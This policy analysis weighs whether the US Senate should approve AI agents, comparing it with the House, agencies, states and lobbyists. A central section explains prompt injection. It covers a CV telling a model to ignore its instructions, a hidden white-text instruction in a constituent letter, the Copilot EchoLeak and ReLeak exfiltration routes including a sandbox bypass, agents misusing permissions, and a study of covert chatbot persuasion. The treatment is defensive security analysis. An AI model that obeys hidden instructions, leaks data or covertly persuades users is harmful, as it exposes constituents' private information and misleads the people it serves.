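Most of METR's tasks involve software, and performance on real work can be much worse. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's internal data on how AI performs in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam acknowledges several objections, including that benchmark scores may be a poor basis for estimating horizons and that some of the real tasks may have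 been impossible. Even so, a gap that large is a good reason not to assume an agent can handle a 27-hour office assignment.

METR's newer tests also suggest that models are weaker where the work needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A legislative assistant's work includes tasks with checkable answers, such as finding every provision that amends existing law, and tasks that depend much more on judgement, such as deciding which of 40 letters raises an objection the senator should take seriously.

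## How does the Senate compare with the House, other governments and lobbyists?

The Senate isn't unusual among legislatures in having no approved agents. The House gives its staff a wider choice of chatbots and more help in using them, but it doesn't appear to have approved an agent for members' offices either. Lawmakers in Kansas and South Dakota use chatbots with almost no formal rules. The Senate looks more restrictive compared with the Defense Department, whose personnel build their own agents, and lobbyists, who don't need anyone's approval.

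### The House's rules

The House adopted a general AI policy, known as HITPOL 8, about a year before the Senate adopted its own. The Philadelphia Inquirer traces the House policy to a private meeting in 2024, where House officers, outside experts and about 150 chiefs of staff discussed how much of a role AI should have in the legislative process. The Committee on House Administration (2024) approved the policy that summer, and the chief administrative officer (CAO), who runs most of the House's technology, announced it to staff in September. It sets out principles, permitted and prohibited uses, and protections for House data. Later House language on AI, quoted in POPVOX Foundation's *Next Steps on New AI Rules*, builds on those principles and also calls for AI tools to help with oversight and drafting legislation.

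Elected members are more directly involved in approving AI tools in the House than in the Senate. Nextgov's *House of Representatives adopts baseline policy for AI use* (2024) reports that the CAO reviews a tool for a specific use, and the committee then decides whether to approve it. In the Senate, the Sergeant at Arms (SAA) approved the three chatbots with the support of an internal board.

The House also publishes more about how it manages AI, including progress reports from the committee and the CAO, so outsiders can learn how it approves a tool more easily than which tools it has approved. But the policy is internal, and so is the CAO's list of AI uses. By contrast, the Library of Congress, the Government Publishing Office and the House Clerk all publish their lists.

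By April 2026 the CAO had conditionally approved Copilot, Gemini, ChatGPT Pro and Claude Pro, among other tools, according to a POPVOX review of internal policies, reported by Roll Call. House staff may not put constituents' information or other sensitive material into a chatbot. They also may not use AI to make deepfakes, decide personnel matters or finalise legislation, although it can help draft a bill. In theory, a staffer who breaks the rules could lose access to AI, lose their job or even go to prison.

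The House approves cloud and AI products even when its security staff don't rate them as low-risk. According to the Office of the Chief Administrative Officer's *Semiannual Report* (2026), which covers January to June, the office's security staff rated 90% of the approved products as moderate risk and 1% as high risk.

### Copilot licences and the political filter

The House barred Copilot in early 2024, was testing a version of it by that September and bought 6,000 licences in the summer of 2025. At a hearing that December, published as the Committee on House Administration's *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress* (2026), Representative Stephanie Bice said that 150 members' offices had licences and that every House office could get them from January. Offices are supposed to have a written AI policy before they get licences.

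About half of the licences were in use by August 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, and officials had extended the deal. More than 10,000 staff have enrolled in the House's login security system, so the roughly 3,000 people using a licence made up at most about three in ten staff. Some offices may have preferred other products. A former senior Republican aide told the Post that his office had paid for both ChatGPT and Claude and let staff use them as they liked.

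Copilot also has a filter that blocks requests to criticise a party, politician or political group, including requests for tweets attacking either party. This makes it less useful for some political work, and it shows how an approved tool can mislead staff about what AI can do. A press secretary might reasonably conclude that the underlying model can't write a partisan statement, when the limit comes from how the product is set up.

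In June 2026, after a pilot, the CAO released another secure chatbot to all House staff but did not publicly name it. The CAO also offered job-specific training and a new class called "AI and Legislative Writing". Both chambers now provide every employee with a chatbot, so they differ mainly in their choice of products and the amount of support they offer.

### Has the House approved an agent?

Wilson wrote in the spring that no parliament had formally approved agents. Since then, there appears to have been no public announcement of an agent for House members' offices, and the CAO's August report does not mention one.

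The CAO does run something it calls an agent. In February it gave its technology service desk HelixGPT, which suggests ways for support staff to resolve requests. The staff still do the work, so HelixGPT is closer to what Wilson calls an embedded agent than to one that runs a whole task alone. It contradicts her statement only under the broadest definition of "agent".

House staff might nevertheless have agents through the chatbots on their approved list. OpenAI offers Work and Codex to Pro subscribers, so a House office that pays for ChatGPT Pro may already have an agent, unless the conditions of the approval exclude it. The House has not published those conditions. Senate offices can't get these features by buying their own subscriptions, because the SAA approved only the enterprise version, which its administrators control.

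The CAO is also developing a sandbox, a separate environment where House offices could securely try what its report calls "advanced AI use cases". If the sandbox includes agents, House staff could see how agents fail without giving them access to real files. The Senate's nearest equivalents are the SAA's plans to review agents and to build a language model on its own premises, but neither would necessarily let ordinary staff experiment.

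### What has wider use brought to the House?

The best-known mistake was in the summary of an amendment to the annual defence bill, which the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, submitted in June 2026. A staffer had copied the summary from Claude, and its garbled first line included a time stamp and the words "Claude responded". Luna told the Post that her staffer preferred Claude and had done nothing illegal. House rules didn't forbid what he did either.

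The incident shows that nobody in the office read the summary carefully before sending it, but it doesn't show that AI wrote the amendment. Luna denied that AI wrote it and said she had told her staff to double-check such work, according to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*.

A more serious concern is the workload of the House Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose nonpartisan lawyers turn members' ideas into bills. Congressional staff and outside groups now send the office bills drafted with ChatGPT or Claude, according to The Next Web's summary of a Politico investigation. Politico interviewed eight current and former officials who have worked in or with the office. One person who has advised the office on AI said that its lawyers spend longer fixing these drafts than they would spend writing the bills from scratch.

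The errors can be hard for a non-specialist to spot. Wade Ballou, who led the office from 2016 to 2024, said that AI has trouble choosing between a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion and a grant. A $1,000 credit cuts a person's tax by up to $1,000, while a $1,000 deduction saves someone taxed at 22% only $220. Another source gave the example of a bill defining "state" as the 50 states, which can exclude Washington, DC, and tribal nations from a federal programme. AI drafts may also cite the wrong section of existing law.

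However, the number of requests rose only 5.7% over the first 13 months of the current Congress, to 23,239 from 21,979 in the same period of the previous one. Politico reported a 72% increase, but that covered only the first 60 days (5,623 requests, up from 3,271). If both comparisons count requests in the same way, the office received about 6% fewer requests in the rest of the 13 months than in the same part of the previous Congress.

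AI could still add to the office's work if each request takes longer to handle, but there is no published figure for that. In March, Warren Burke, who heads the office, wrote that it was "bracing for AI to expand our workload", which suggests he expected most of the effect to come later. He also noted that text from outside, whether written by a person or a computer, often takes much longer to review. Politico found no bill written entirely by AI that had reached a vote in either chamber.

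Inexperience may make the problem worse. The office has 59% more attorneys than it did three Congresses ago, but their average experience has fallen by 22%. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* argues that the decline in drafting expertise began long before chatbots. For much of the postwar period, the House's tax committee could settle a policy in plain terms before specialist drafters put it into legal language. In the mid-1990s, the committee began to require the legal text first. Chatbots make it even easier to skip the discussion with a specialist, although the blog suggests that staff could also use them to prepare for it.

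The office has had more success with a specialised tool, the Comparative Print Suite, which shows how a bill would change the U.S. Code. When the tool can't place a change with confidence, it returns an error, so staff know where they need to look. A general chatbot or agent might not do this. The office is also testing Copilot for tasks such as legal research.

Most of the AI text that reaches the public record is probably more ceremonial. In *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Decker ran the Congressional Record and all proposed bills from the last two Congresses through software that detects AI writing. The software classed 25% of documents in the most recent three months of the Record as AI-generated. It classed about 3% of floor speeches as largely AI-written, compared with 26% of "extensions of remarks", where members place tributes, congratulations and commentary that they don't deliver aloud.

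AI use was higher in the House than in the Senate, even after Decker allowed for members' ages and the greater number of extensions from the House. The House's longer list of approved tools may have contributed, but the difference alone doesn't prove that. Decker found that AI use had no effect on the policies in bills or on how many bills members produced. A commenter from the POPVOX Foundation objected that bill counts don't measure oversight, the quality of legislation or help for constituents. Decker also withdrew a finding that aides carry AI use from one office to another, after discovering a statistical error. The estimates depend on the accuracy of the detector, which can't identify an aide who used AI for research but wrote the speech alone.

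### Executive agencies have cheaper tools and more agents

Executive agencies publish more of their AI rules than Congress does, and they are offered AI for $1 a year or less through OneGov, according to FedScoop. Under OneGov, the General Services Administration negotiates prices for the whole government. In 2025 the House CAO was reviewing which of these deals might apply to Congress, FedScoop reported, but it is unclear whether either chamber received such a price.

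The Defense Department is the clearest example of agents in government. In spring 2026 its personnel built more than 103,000 agents, which Wilson says do jobs such as drafting reports, analysing images and processing financial data. Someone can create an agent in minutes and then abandon it, so the total isn't a count of current users. But it does mean that many defence officials have given an agent a task and seen the result, which Senate staff have no general permission to do at work.

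This difference matters for oversight as well as productivity. A person familiar with the House's operations told the Post that Congress can't oversee the executive branch effectively unless it keeps pace with how that branch works. For example, a Senate aide who had used an agent might think to ask which files the Pentagon's agents can open and who checks their reports. The aide could also learn to ask this from an audit or a good briefing, so hands-on access is only one way to close the gap.

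### State legislatures have fewer rules

Some state lawmakers can use whichever chatbot they like. KMUW's *Some Kansas lawmakers use AI chatbots in the Statehouse* reports that Kansas has no rules against members using one to answer constituents or write press releases. Members also use chatbots to summarise bills and get quick background on unfamiliar subjects. Several said they use them because of the pace of the session, in which the state House once voted on 113 bills in two days. The legislature's technology chief, Altaf Uddin, opposes using AI to draft bills because adding or dropping a "not" can reverse what a law means.

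South Dakota's lawmakers have gone further. *Artificial intelligence crept into lawmaking in 2026, prompting excitement — and concern* (Hult, 2026) reports that Representative Scott Odenbach has asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, for first drafts of bills, and that Representative Kent Roe runs all of his drafts through it. State Senator Amber Hulse had two days, alongside her other work, to find out how other states handle reports of suicide threats, and she used AI to do it. She has no full-time staff, so she uses a chatbot for work that a US senator would give to an aide.

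The state's Legislative Research Council, which reviews every bill, has no formal AI policy. Its head, John McCullough, once got an answer from an AI tool that cited a South Dakota law that didn't exist. When he pointed this out, its reply attributed the law to North Dakota, where it didn't exist either. As a precaution, Roe asks the same question ten times and trusts the result if nine answers are similar. This could catch random mistakes but not consistent ones.

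Lawmakers in both states described using AI mostly as a chatbot, with a person asking each question. Greater freedom had let them use AI for more of their work, but there was little sign that it had given them experience with agents.

### Foreign parliaments

Many foreign parliaments use AI, but this is weak evidence of what their staff are allowed to do with it. *Representative Bodies in the AI Era* (2024) names projects in Brazil, Estonia, Italy and the European Parliament, among others. A parliament could use AI to transcribe speeches while still forbidding aides to paste documents into ChatGPT. In April 2026, the officials who run the German Bundestag and the British House of Commons discussed how to adopt AI, which suggests that other large parliaments were also still working out their approach.

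The best evidence about agents abroad is Wilson's statement that no parliament had approved them. She trains parliamentarians in several countries, so she is more likely than most people to hear of an exception. But her statement was one sentence in a newsletter, not a published survey, and a parliament may have approved an agent in the months since. The available evidence suggests that the Senate's position was normal in the spring, though it may be less so now.

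### Do lobbyists already use agents on Congress?

Wilson wrote in the same newsletter that lobbyists and advocacy groups were already using agents to monitor policy, track legislation and contact Congress on behalf of their users. She gave no examples or numbers, and it is unknown how many groups do this. The claim is plausible because any organisation can buy commercial products that do these things. For example, an advocacy group could have an agent check committee notices every morning and draft a letter to each member who is about to vote.

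The evidence that lobbyists use simpler AI tools is better. In Bloomberg Government's *Lobbyists Flirt with AI While Remaining Cautious of its Promises*, an article from the earlier years of chatbots, Cristina Antelo of the firm Ferox Strategies said that junior colleagues used AI to monitor and transcribe congressional hearings. Other lobbyists said they would resist using it to write bills. The House's lawyers now receive AI-drafted bills from outside groups, which suggests that this reluctance has weakened, at least among some people who try to influence Congress.

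Congress had a problem with automated messages before AI agents arrived. In the first half of 2026, the House processed more than 20 million messages through a system for mass email campaigns, or about 46,000 for each of its 435 voting members, according to the Office of the Chief Administrative Officer. The total doesn't show how many of these messages constituents wrote themselves and how many software wrote for them. Agents could make the messages harder to sort by writing each one differently, so that a campaign looks like thousands of separate letters.

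## Why keep agents out of Senate systems?

The strongest reason to keep agents away from Senate data is that AI developers do not know how to make a language model reliably ignore instructions hidden in what it reads. Anyone can write to a senator, so an agent that handled an office's mail would constantly read text from strangers, some of whom might want to trick it. The Sergeant at Arms (SAA) does not publish its criteria for approving tools, so its reasoning may differ, but a security office could refuse agents for this reason alone, however useful they are.

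### How a letter can take control of an agent

Ordinary software can keep instructions separate from data. A well-built website, for example, stores what a visitor types into a form as text and never runs it as a command. A language model has no such barrier. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of any document as one sequence of text, so it can follow a sentence in a document as if it were an instruction. Security researchers call an attack that exploits this "prompt injection".

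In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of software that scores job applications. An applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview, and the model may do so. Developers can make this harder by labelling outside text as data, or by training models to put their developers' instructions first. Filters that block known phrases help less, because an attacker can reword the attack endlessly. David C thinks developers may never fully solve the problem, and advises them to limit the harm a successful attack could do.

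The software developer Willison (2025) writes in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that data can leak whenever a system can reach private information, reads text an attacker may have written, and can send data out. An agent working in a Senate inbox would meet all three conditions.

Suppose an office lets an agent read its mail and casework files, and send routine replies. The casework files cover constituents the office is helping with problems at federal agencies. Someone writes in about a delayed passport and adds a paragraph in white text on a white background, telling the agent to find every open case that mentions a certain employer and list the names in its reply. An aide who opens the message sees only the passport question. If the agent follows the hidden instructions, it sends the names to that person, even though no staff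 member has been careless. A company might reduce this risk by accepting mail only from known customers, but a senator's office can't restrict mail from constituents that way.

If an aide pastes the same letter into a chatbot such as Copilot Chat, the hidden text might distort the summary too. But the SAA has set up Copilot so that it can access only what the aide puts in the prompt, so the letter can't make it search the casework files.

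### Leaks through Microsoft 365 Copilot

Researchers have repeatedly demonstrated this kind of attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version of Copilot that can search an organisation's email and files. In June 2025, SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* described EchoLeak, a flaw that could have let an attacker extract data without the victim clicking on anything. The security company Aim Security found it, and Microsoft fixed it and said nobody had exploited it. A year later, other researchers disclosed a way to steal emails, calendar entries and files if the victim clicked one link on a genuine Microsoft address, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*.

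The team that discovered EchoLeak, now part of Cato Networks, announced three more flaws on 3 December 2026. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presented them as ways to steal data using an email. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) explains how they worked. The attacker sends the victim an email containing hidden instructions, and the victim doesn't have to open it. When the victim later asks Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot retrieves the email as background and follows the instructions.

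The three flaws differed in how the data then got out:

- Copilot put confidential information into the web address of an image. When the victim's browser loaded the image, a Microsoft service passed the address to the attacker's server.
- Copilot saved a document containing a similar link, which Microsoft's own background software later opened.
- Copilot ran a short program that sent the data directly. The program ran in a sandbox that should have had no network connection, but the researchers got around the restriction.

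Microsoft fixed the sandbox flaw on 17 September, the document flaw on 11 November and the image flaw on 15 November. Cato had reported all three by 20 August, so the image flaw stayed open for at least 87 days after Microsoft learned of it. Cato knew of no customers affected by the flaws.

The Senate's free version of Copilot Chat doesn't search email on its own, so it should not have retrieved the malicious message. House offices with paid Copilot licences may have been more exposed, if the House has connected those licences to email. The SAA's cautious setup was therefore beneficial in 2026, though nobody is known to have used these flaws in an attack.

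The flaws also show that "read-only" permissions, which let an agent open files but not change them or send messages, are weaker protection than they sound. The image attack didn't require Copilot to have permission to send email. An office that wanted a read-only agent in its inbox would also have to block the agent's other outside connections, and check for new ones each time the supplier added a feature.

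### What do security agencies advise?

Six security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US recommend that organisations use AI agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never give them broad access to sensitive data, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's version of their joint advice. CISA (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, announced the advice on 1 May, and Canada republished it as the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026).

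The agencies also describe failures that can happen without hidden text. In one of their examples, a company gives an agent wide access to its computers so the agent can install security updates. An employee outside the IT department asks it to install an update and clear the firewall logs, which record traffic into and out of the network. The agent does both because it has permission to delete the logs, even though the employee doesn't. In a Senate office, an intern might get an agent to open a personnel file that the intern couldn't open directly. An agent can also misread an honest request. If asked to keep a system running, it might turn off security updates to avoid restarts.

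This advice supports keeping agents away from constituents' letters, but it doesn't support a complete ban. The tasks the agencies consider suitable are fairly close to those in the Senate's Tier 1, which covers non-sensitive data. The SAA could follow the advice and still approve an agent for Tier 1 work. The National Security Agency, one of the six agencies, is part of the Defense Department, which was using agents for unclassified work that spring.

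More recent federal advice also assumes that organisations will use agents and that some will misbehave. In October, Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* that three US agencies had listed ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents, from preparation to recovery and reporting.

### What does a legislature have to lose?

People who ask a senator for help often have to disclose medical, tax or immigration details. An aide using a chatbot can remove names and other identifying details from a letter before entering it, as the Senate's AI policy in effect requires. An agent with access to the inbox would read the letter before anyone had removed those details. The office could have other software remove names first, but that software would sometimes miss one, and a detailed account of an unusual illness can identify someone without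 a name.

Foreign governments and criminals have reasons to want this material. Schuman, Wong and Vitka told senators in *Haiman Wong Senate Appropriations Committee Testimony on Enhancing Cybersecurity Support* that staff are valuable targets because they know about constituents' problems, political strategy and sensitive communications. Their testimony concerned personal phones and accounts, but an agent that could search an office's files would give an attacker much of the same information in one place.

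Files from whistleblowers and investigations are even harder to protect. Suppose an employee of an AI company tells a Senate committee that the company concealed the results of a safety test. If the committee's agent runs on that company's model, the complaint could end up on that company's servers. An aide could also paste the complaint into the company's chatbot, but would at least have a chance to think first, whereas an agent might open the file while looking for something else. Microsoft can fix a flaw in its software, but the fix wouldn't undo the disclosure of a whistleblower's name to their employer.

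Some safeguards create new risks. David C suggests keeping enough records to spot suspicious activity, possibly including all of the model's inputs and outputs. In an investigation, such a log would contain witnesses' names and show what the committee suspected. The Senate would have to control the log, and probably keep the most sensitive files out of the agent's reach.

The Senate also oversees the executive branch, so it has reason to worry about the executive's influence over its suppliers. The dispute over Claude showed how quickly the executive can turn against an AI company. If a committee relied on one company's agent, a similar dispute could interrupt its work, or the company might be slow to resist a demand from the executive for the committee's records. The Senate already depends on Microsoft's systems for email and documents. Agents would add to this dependence, because records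 of their searches would also show what staff are investigating.

The SAA is considering running a model on the Senate's own premises, which would address much of this. It would keep the data away from both the supplier and the executive, though the model might be weaker than the best commercial ones and would still be vulnerable to prompt injection. Using several suppliers would make it easier to drop any one of them. But each additional supplier with access to Senate data could leak it, so using several suits public data better than private files.

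### Could AI companies use their products to influence staff?

Microsoft, Google and OpenAI all have a stake in AI law, and any of them could in principle instruct its chatbot to favour the company's position. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how well such covert persuasion works. They built a chatbot and had registered voters from three states use it for four weeks, then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

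The eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point in the intended direction. The 95% confidence interval ran from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect on this question could be zero. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was statistically significant but about a tenth the size of the open conversation's effect.

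One reason is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never encountered the subject. An aide who works on AI bills might ask about AI policy every day, giving a supplier far more openings to persuade. More openings didn't make the covert arguments more effective in the experiment, but even the third of participants with the most predicted openings averaged fewer than two persuasive conversations each, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of daily exposure.

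Staff also differ from the voters in the study. Velez and colleagues note that politically engaged people tend to be the hardest to persuade, and an aide who has heard lobbyists argue about a bill for months is probably hard to sway. But aides often ask for arguments directly. A request for the best case against making AI companies liable for harm is more like the open conversation than like a passing remark about basic income.

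The study also measured opinions, but a chatbot could affect a senator's decision without changing an aide's mind. If it left the best objection out of a summary, the aide might forward the summary without noticing. An agent could do this less visibly, because it also chooses which documents to open. The study didn't test such omissions, and it doesn't show that any AI company tries to influence its users this way.

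The possibility of influence is a weak reason to exclude agents specifically, since the Senate has already approved chatbots from the same companies. Staff could ask several companies' products the same question and compare the answers. Velez and colleagues recommend independent audits, which could detect covert persuasion because it has to appear in what the chatbot writes. Neither check would work as well against a bias that all the companies share, such as opposition to a rule that would cost each of them money.

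### Cost and slow procurement

Agents would probably cost the Senate more than chatbots. An agent can call the model hundreds of times during a long assignment, while a chatbot calls it once to answer a question. The SAA would also need people to set permissions, read logs and respond when something went wrong. Dozens of other AI tools were already waiting for a decision in April, so a full review of an agent could delay tools that more staff would use.

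If its review is slow, the SAA also risks approving an outdated agent. At METR's estimated rate of growth, the length of task that AI can complete roughly triples during a six-month review. By the end, the agent would be well behind the best available, or the supplier would have updated it and made some of the testing obsolete. The SAA could partly address this by approving a fixed set of permissions and retesting whenever the supplier changed the model or added a feature.

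Even a very low price, like the $1 deals that FedScoop reported for executive agencies, could leave the Senate dependent on a vendor. If the Senate got a similar offer for agents and built its routines around them, it could later have to negotiate a much higher price with a company whose products it was trying to regulate. But a short trial with a few dozen users would not cost much or create much dependence.

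### What could staff try safely?

Most of these objections concern agents that work on Senate data, and they are much weaker when staff try an agent on public information. The table compares what an attacker's hidden text could do in four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Worst likely result of hidden text | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Chat, with a letter pasted in | A distorted answer, or a leak of what the aide pasted in | The aide controls what goes in and reads what comes out |
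| Agent with full access to an inbox | A leak of private files, or messages sent in the senator's name | A person approves each outgoing message |
| Read-only agent in an inbox | A leak of private files by an indirect route, such as an image link | The SAA blocks the agent's outside connections |
| Agent on a separate machine, with public data | A wrong answer, an unwanted action on a website, or a leak of the aide's instructions | The machine holds no Senate data |

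For the last arrangement, the SAA could set aside laptops that never connect to the Senate's network and create accounts just for the trial. Aides could give the agent published bills, hearing transcripts and the U.S. Code. The agent would still read text from strangers whenever it opened a web page, and it could send data out, but it would have almost nothing private to send. This protection would hold even if the supplier's sandbox failed, as Copilot's did.

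The aides' own instructions could still reveal a senator's plans. For example, a request to compare six ways of taxing data centres suggests that the senator may be planning a bill. Staff could avoid this by testing the agent on laws that Congress has already passed, which would also give them a known answer to check its work against. To prevent unwanted actions, the SAA could require a person's approval before the agent submitted a form or posted anything.

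Logging is also much less of a problem when the data are public. The SAA could record everything the agent did and let staff read the record to see where the agent went wrong. Staff could also write letters from invented constituents, hide an instruction in one, and see whether the agent followed it. This would teach them about prompt injection without putting a real person's information at risk.

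A trial like this would not show how well an agent handles real casework. Joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommends introducing agents in phases, giving them more access only as the organisation learns their limits. If the agent failed too often in the public phase, the SAA could stop there and would have evidence for keeping agents away from Senate data.

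Refusing even a limited trial also carries a security risk, because staff can buy agents themselves. Schuman and colleagues warned that attackers who can't break into the Senate's systems will look for "vulnerable side doors", and that personal accounts often provide them. The congressional aide who put years of text messages into his own Claude account may have created one. The SAA can't set permissions or read logs on accounts it doesn't manage.

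## Does using advanced AI help people understand it?

It probably helps if people test the system carefully on work they know well. There appears to be no study of whether it helps legislative staff, though, so the worry about the Senate's limited access relies on evidence from other groups. The argument behind that worry has four steps:

1. Senate staff know AI mainly as a chatbot.
2. They form their general picture of AI from the products they use.
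3. This picture leads them to underrate how much AI can do unsupervised and how fast it is improving.
4. They pass the mistake on to senators, who then write worse laws.

### Which steps have evidence?

The claim that staff know only chatbots is too strong, since at least one congressional aide uses a personal Claude account to maintain his press database and run a budget. More than a dozen Democratic senators also described experimenting with chatbots in NOTUS's *Lawmakers on Capitol Hill Are Learning to Love AI*. They used Claude most, though the SAA has not approved it for staff. Angus King of Maine used it to look up wind and solar capacity during a hearing with the energy secretary, and Mark Kelly of Arizona tried to build his own applications with it. Most of the others used AI for simpler tasks, such as research and drafting, so it is still roughly right that they have seen AI work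 only as a chatbot.

Several people in Congress believe that people come to understand AI by using it. Bernie Sanders told NOTUS that people can't understand the subject "unless you get a sense of what the technology is about", and Kelly said he downloaded Claude partly to learn what it could do. Wilson gives congressional staff similar advice in the POPVOX Foundation's newsletter. But even a short encounter can leave a lasting impression. Jeff Merkley of Oregon recalled that about three sentences of conversation with an early voice assistant, possibly Amazon's Alexa, "freaked me out", though he would learn very little about current agents from using that assistant.

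Senators rely on staff for technical subjects, so a staffer's mistake could plausibly reach a bill, though there is no known case of this happening with AI. No one has published a comparison between what staff think agents can do and what agents actually do. The claim that staff underrate AI is therefore a guess, and the rest of the argument depends on it.

### Surveys of legislators and staff

Pollsters usually ask policymakers how often they use AI or which rules they prefer, and seldom test what they know. The consulting firm Penta Group surveyed 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff between 3 February and 20 April 2026, according to its *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026). Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reported that 27% of them said AI informed their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025, and that six in ten used it at least once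 a day. These figures combine Congress with the executive branch. They show that policymakers learn from AI, but do not measure what they know about it.

Republicans in the survey were more likely than Democrats to use AI daily (69% to 57%), and Democrats were more likely to avoid it entirely (13% to 5%). Axios suggested that this gap could affect how lawmakers understand and regulate AI. The gap also makes the effect of using AI hard to measure, because comparing heavy and light users in Congress would partly mean comparing Republicans and Democrats.

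The parties disagreed about AI rules before modern chatbots existed. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) describes a survey that researchers emailed to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Only 129 offices, about 2%, answered. Among them, 67% of Democrats preferred formal government regulation of AI, compared with 38% of Republicans.

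About two-thirds of these legislators said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, and 73% called its social and ethical risks a major concern. Those who answered may have been unusually interested in AI, but their answers show that people can want to regulate it without having used anything like ChatGPT.

Knowing more about AI might even make agreement harder. Almost all the legislators (96%) supported the "careful management" of AI, but that phrase is too vague to commit them to much. Jacobson and colleagues also studied four state laws and found that the parties cooperated more easily while the problem was still vaguely defined. In 2019, Illinois legislators from both parties passed a bill requiring employers to tell applicants when AI reviewed their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans opposed an amendment that required certain employers to report applicants'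 race. Better-informed senators might therefore write more precise bills but have more trouble passing them.

Legislators who use AI can still be unsure how to regulate it. In an anonymous March 2026 poll of 40 Ohio legislators, reported in Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026), most used AI in their work, but 20% of the Democrats and 24% of the Republicans could not say whether the federal government or the states should regulate it. More practice with a chatbot would do little to settle that question, because it is mainly about federalism. The same is true of the question put to congressional aides in Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026), where 57% wanted a combination of federal and state rules.

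An experiment could measure the effect of access directly. For example, the SAA could recruit 100 volunteers to use an agent that works only on public data, and give 50 of them, chosen by lottery, access a month early. At the end of that month, all 100 would predict which of 20 tasks the agent could complete. If the 50 with access predicted more accurately, access would be the likely reason, because the lottery would make the two groups similar in other ways.

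### Do people who use AI more see it more accurately?

People who use AI more tend to think better of it. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) reports an online survey in which 93% of participants used generative AI. Both casual users and those who called themselves proficient at complex tasks were overwhelmingly positive about its capabilities and impact, while most non-users had a negative opinion of both. The largest difference may therefore be between using AI at all and not using it.

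A favourable opinion of AI may be inaccurate. The survey also can't show that using AI caused the opinion, because people who expect little from AI may never try it and people who have a bad experience may stop using it.

People who use AI may still worry about it. For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025. Of these, 93% had used a chatbot, 77% felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits and 70% felt worried about the risks, so at least 47% felt both. The participants came from an online research platform and were mostly confident with technology, so they may have used AI more than the average Briton.

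Some studies link greater use to less concern about particular risks. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) reviews earlier research and concludes that people with more experience or knowledge of AI generally have more positive attitudes to it. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked the public about hypothetical AI systems that have experiences of their own. People who used generative AI more were less likely to think such systems would be especially dangerous to humanity and more likely to oppose banning them.

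If use causes these attitudes, better tools could make Senate staff less worried about AI. That would be a problem for anyone who wants staff to have agents so that they take the risks more seriously. But these studies measured generative AI use in general, and an aide who watches an agent make a serious mistake might react differently.

Two experiments offer better evidence of cause and effect, but they tested advice to users, not access to stronger systems. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) randomly assigned some participants to read a general warning before talking to a chatbot that tried to change their views. The warning made the chatbot less persuasive. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested software that informs people about risks while they use a chatbot. Participants became more cautious and rated the chatbot's answers as less correct,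 but their overall trust in AI changed little. The study didn't measure whether the answers were correct, so some participants may have become suspicious of correct answers too.

The SAA could give this kind of advice without approving another product. A warning about hidden instructions, for example, would take a minute to read. It might improve how staff use the chatbots they already have, though it would not show them how an agent works through a long task.

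Practice without instruction may also make people overconfident. In *Exploring Student Perception on Gen AI Adoption in Higher Education* (2026), more than 60% of students called themselves very or extremely familiar with generative AI. The study suggests that many of them confused being able to prompt a chatbot with understanding its limits, and that such students are less likely to sign up for voluntary training. Self-ratings can't show how many students made this mistake, but the most confident Senate aides could likewise skip optional training.

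### What do demonstrations teach lawmakers?

Lawmakers can see an AI system demonstrated without having an account. Representative Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat, read an AI-written speech on the House floor in 2023 to show what AI could do, according to NOTUS. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, used a deepfake of himself to raise awareness of the technology. Sanders released a video of himself asking Claude, on a phone, about data privacy and data centres.

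The deepfake is probably the most informative of these examples, because it shows directly that software can imitate a real person. A chatbot's answers about data centres show much less about what AI can do, and nothing about how it behaves when it has access to someone's files.

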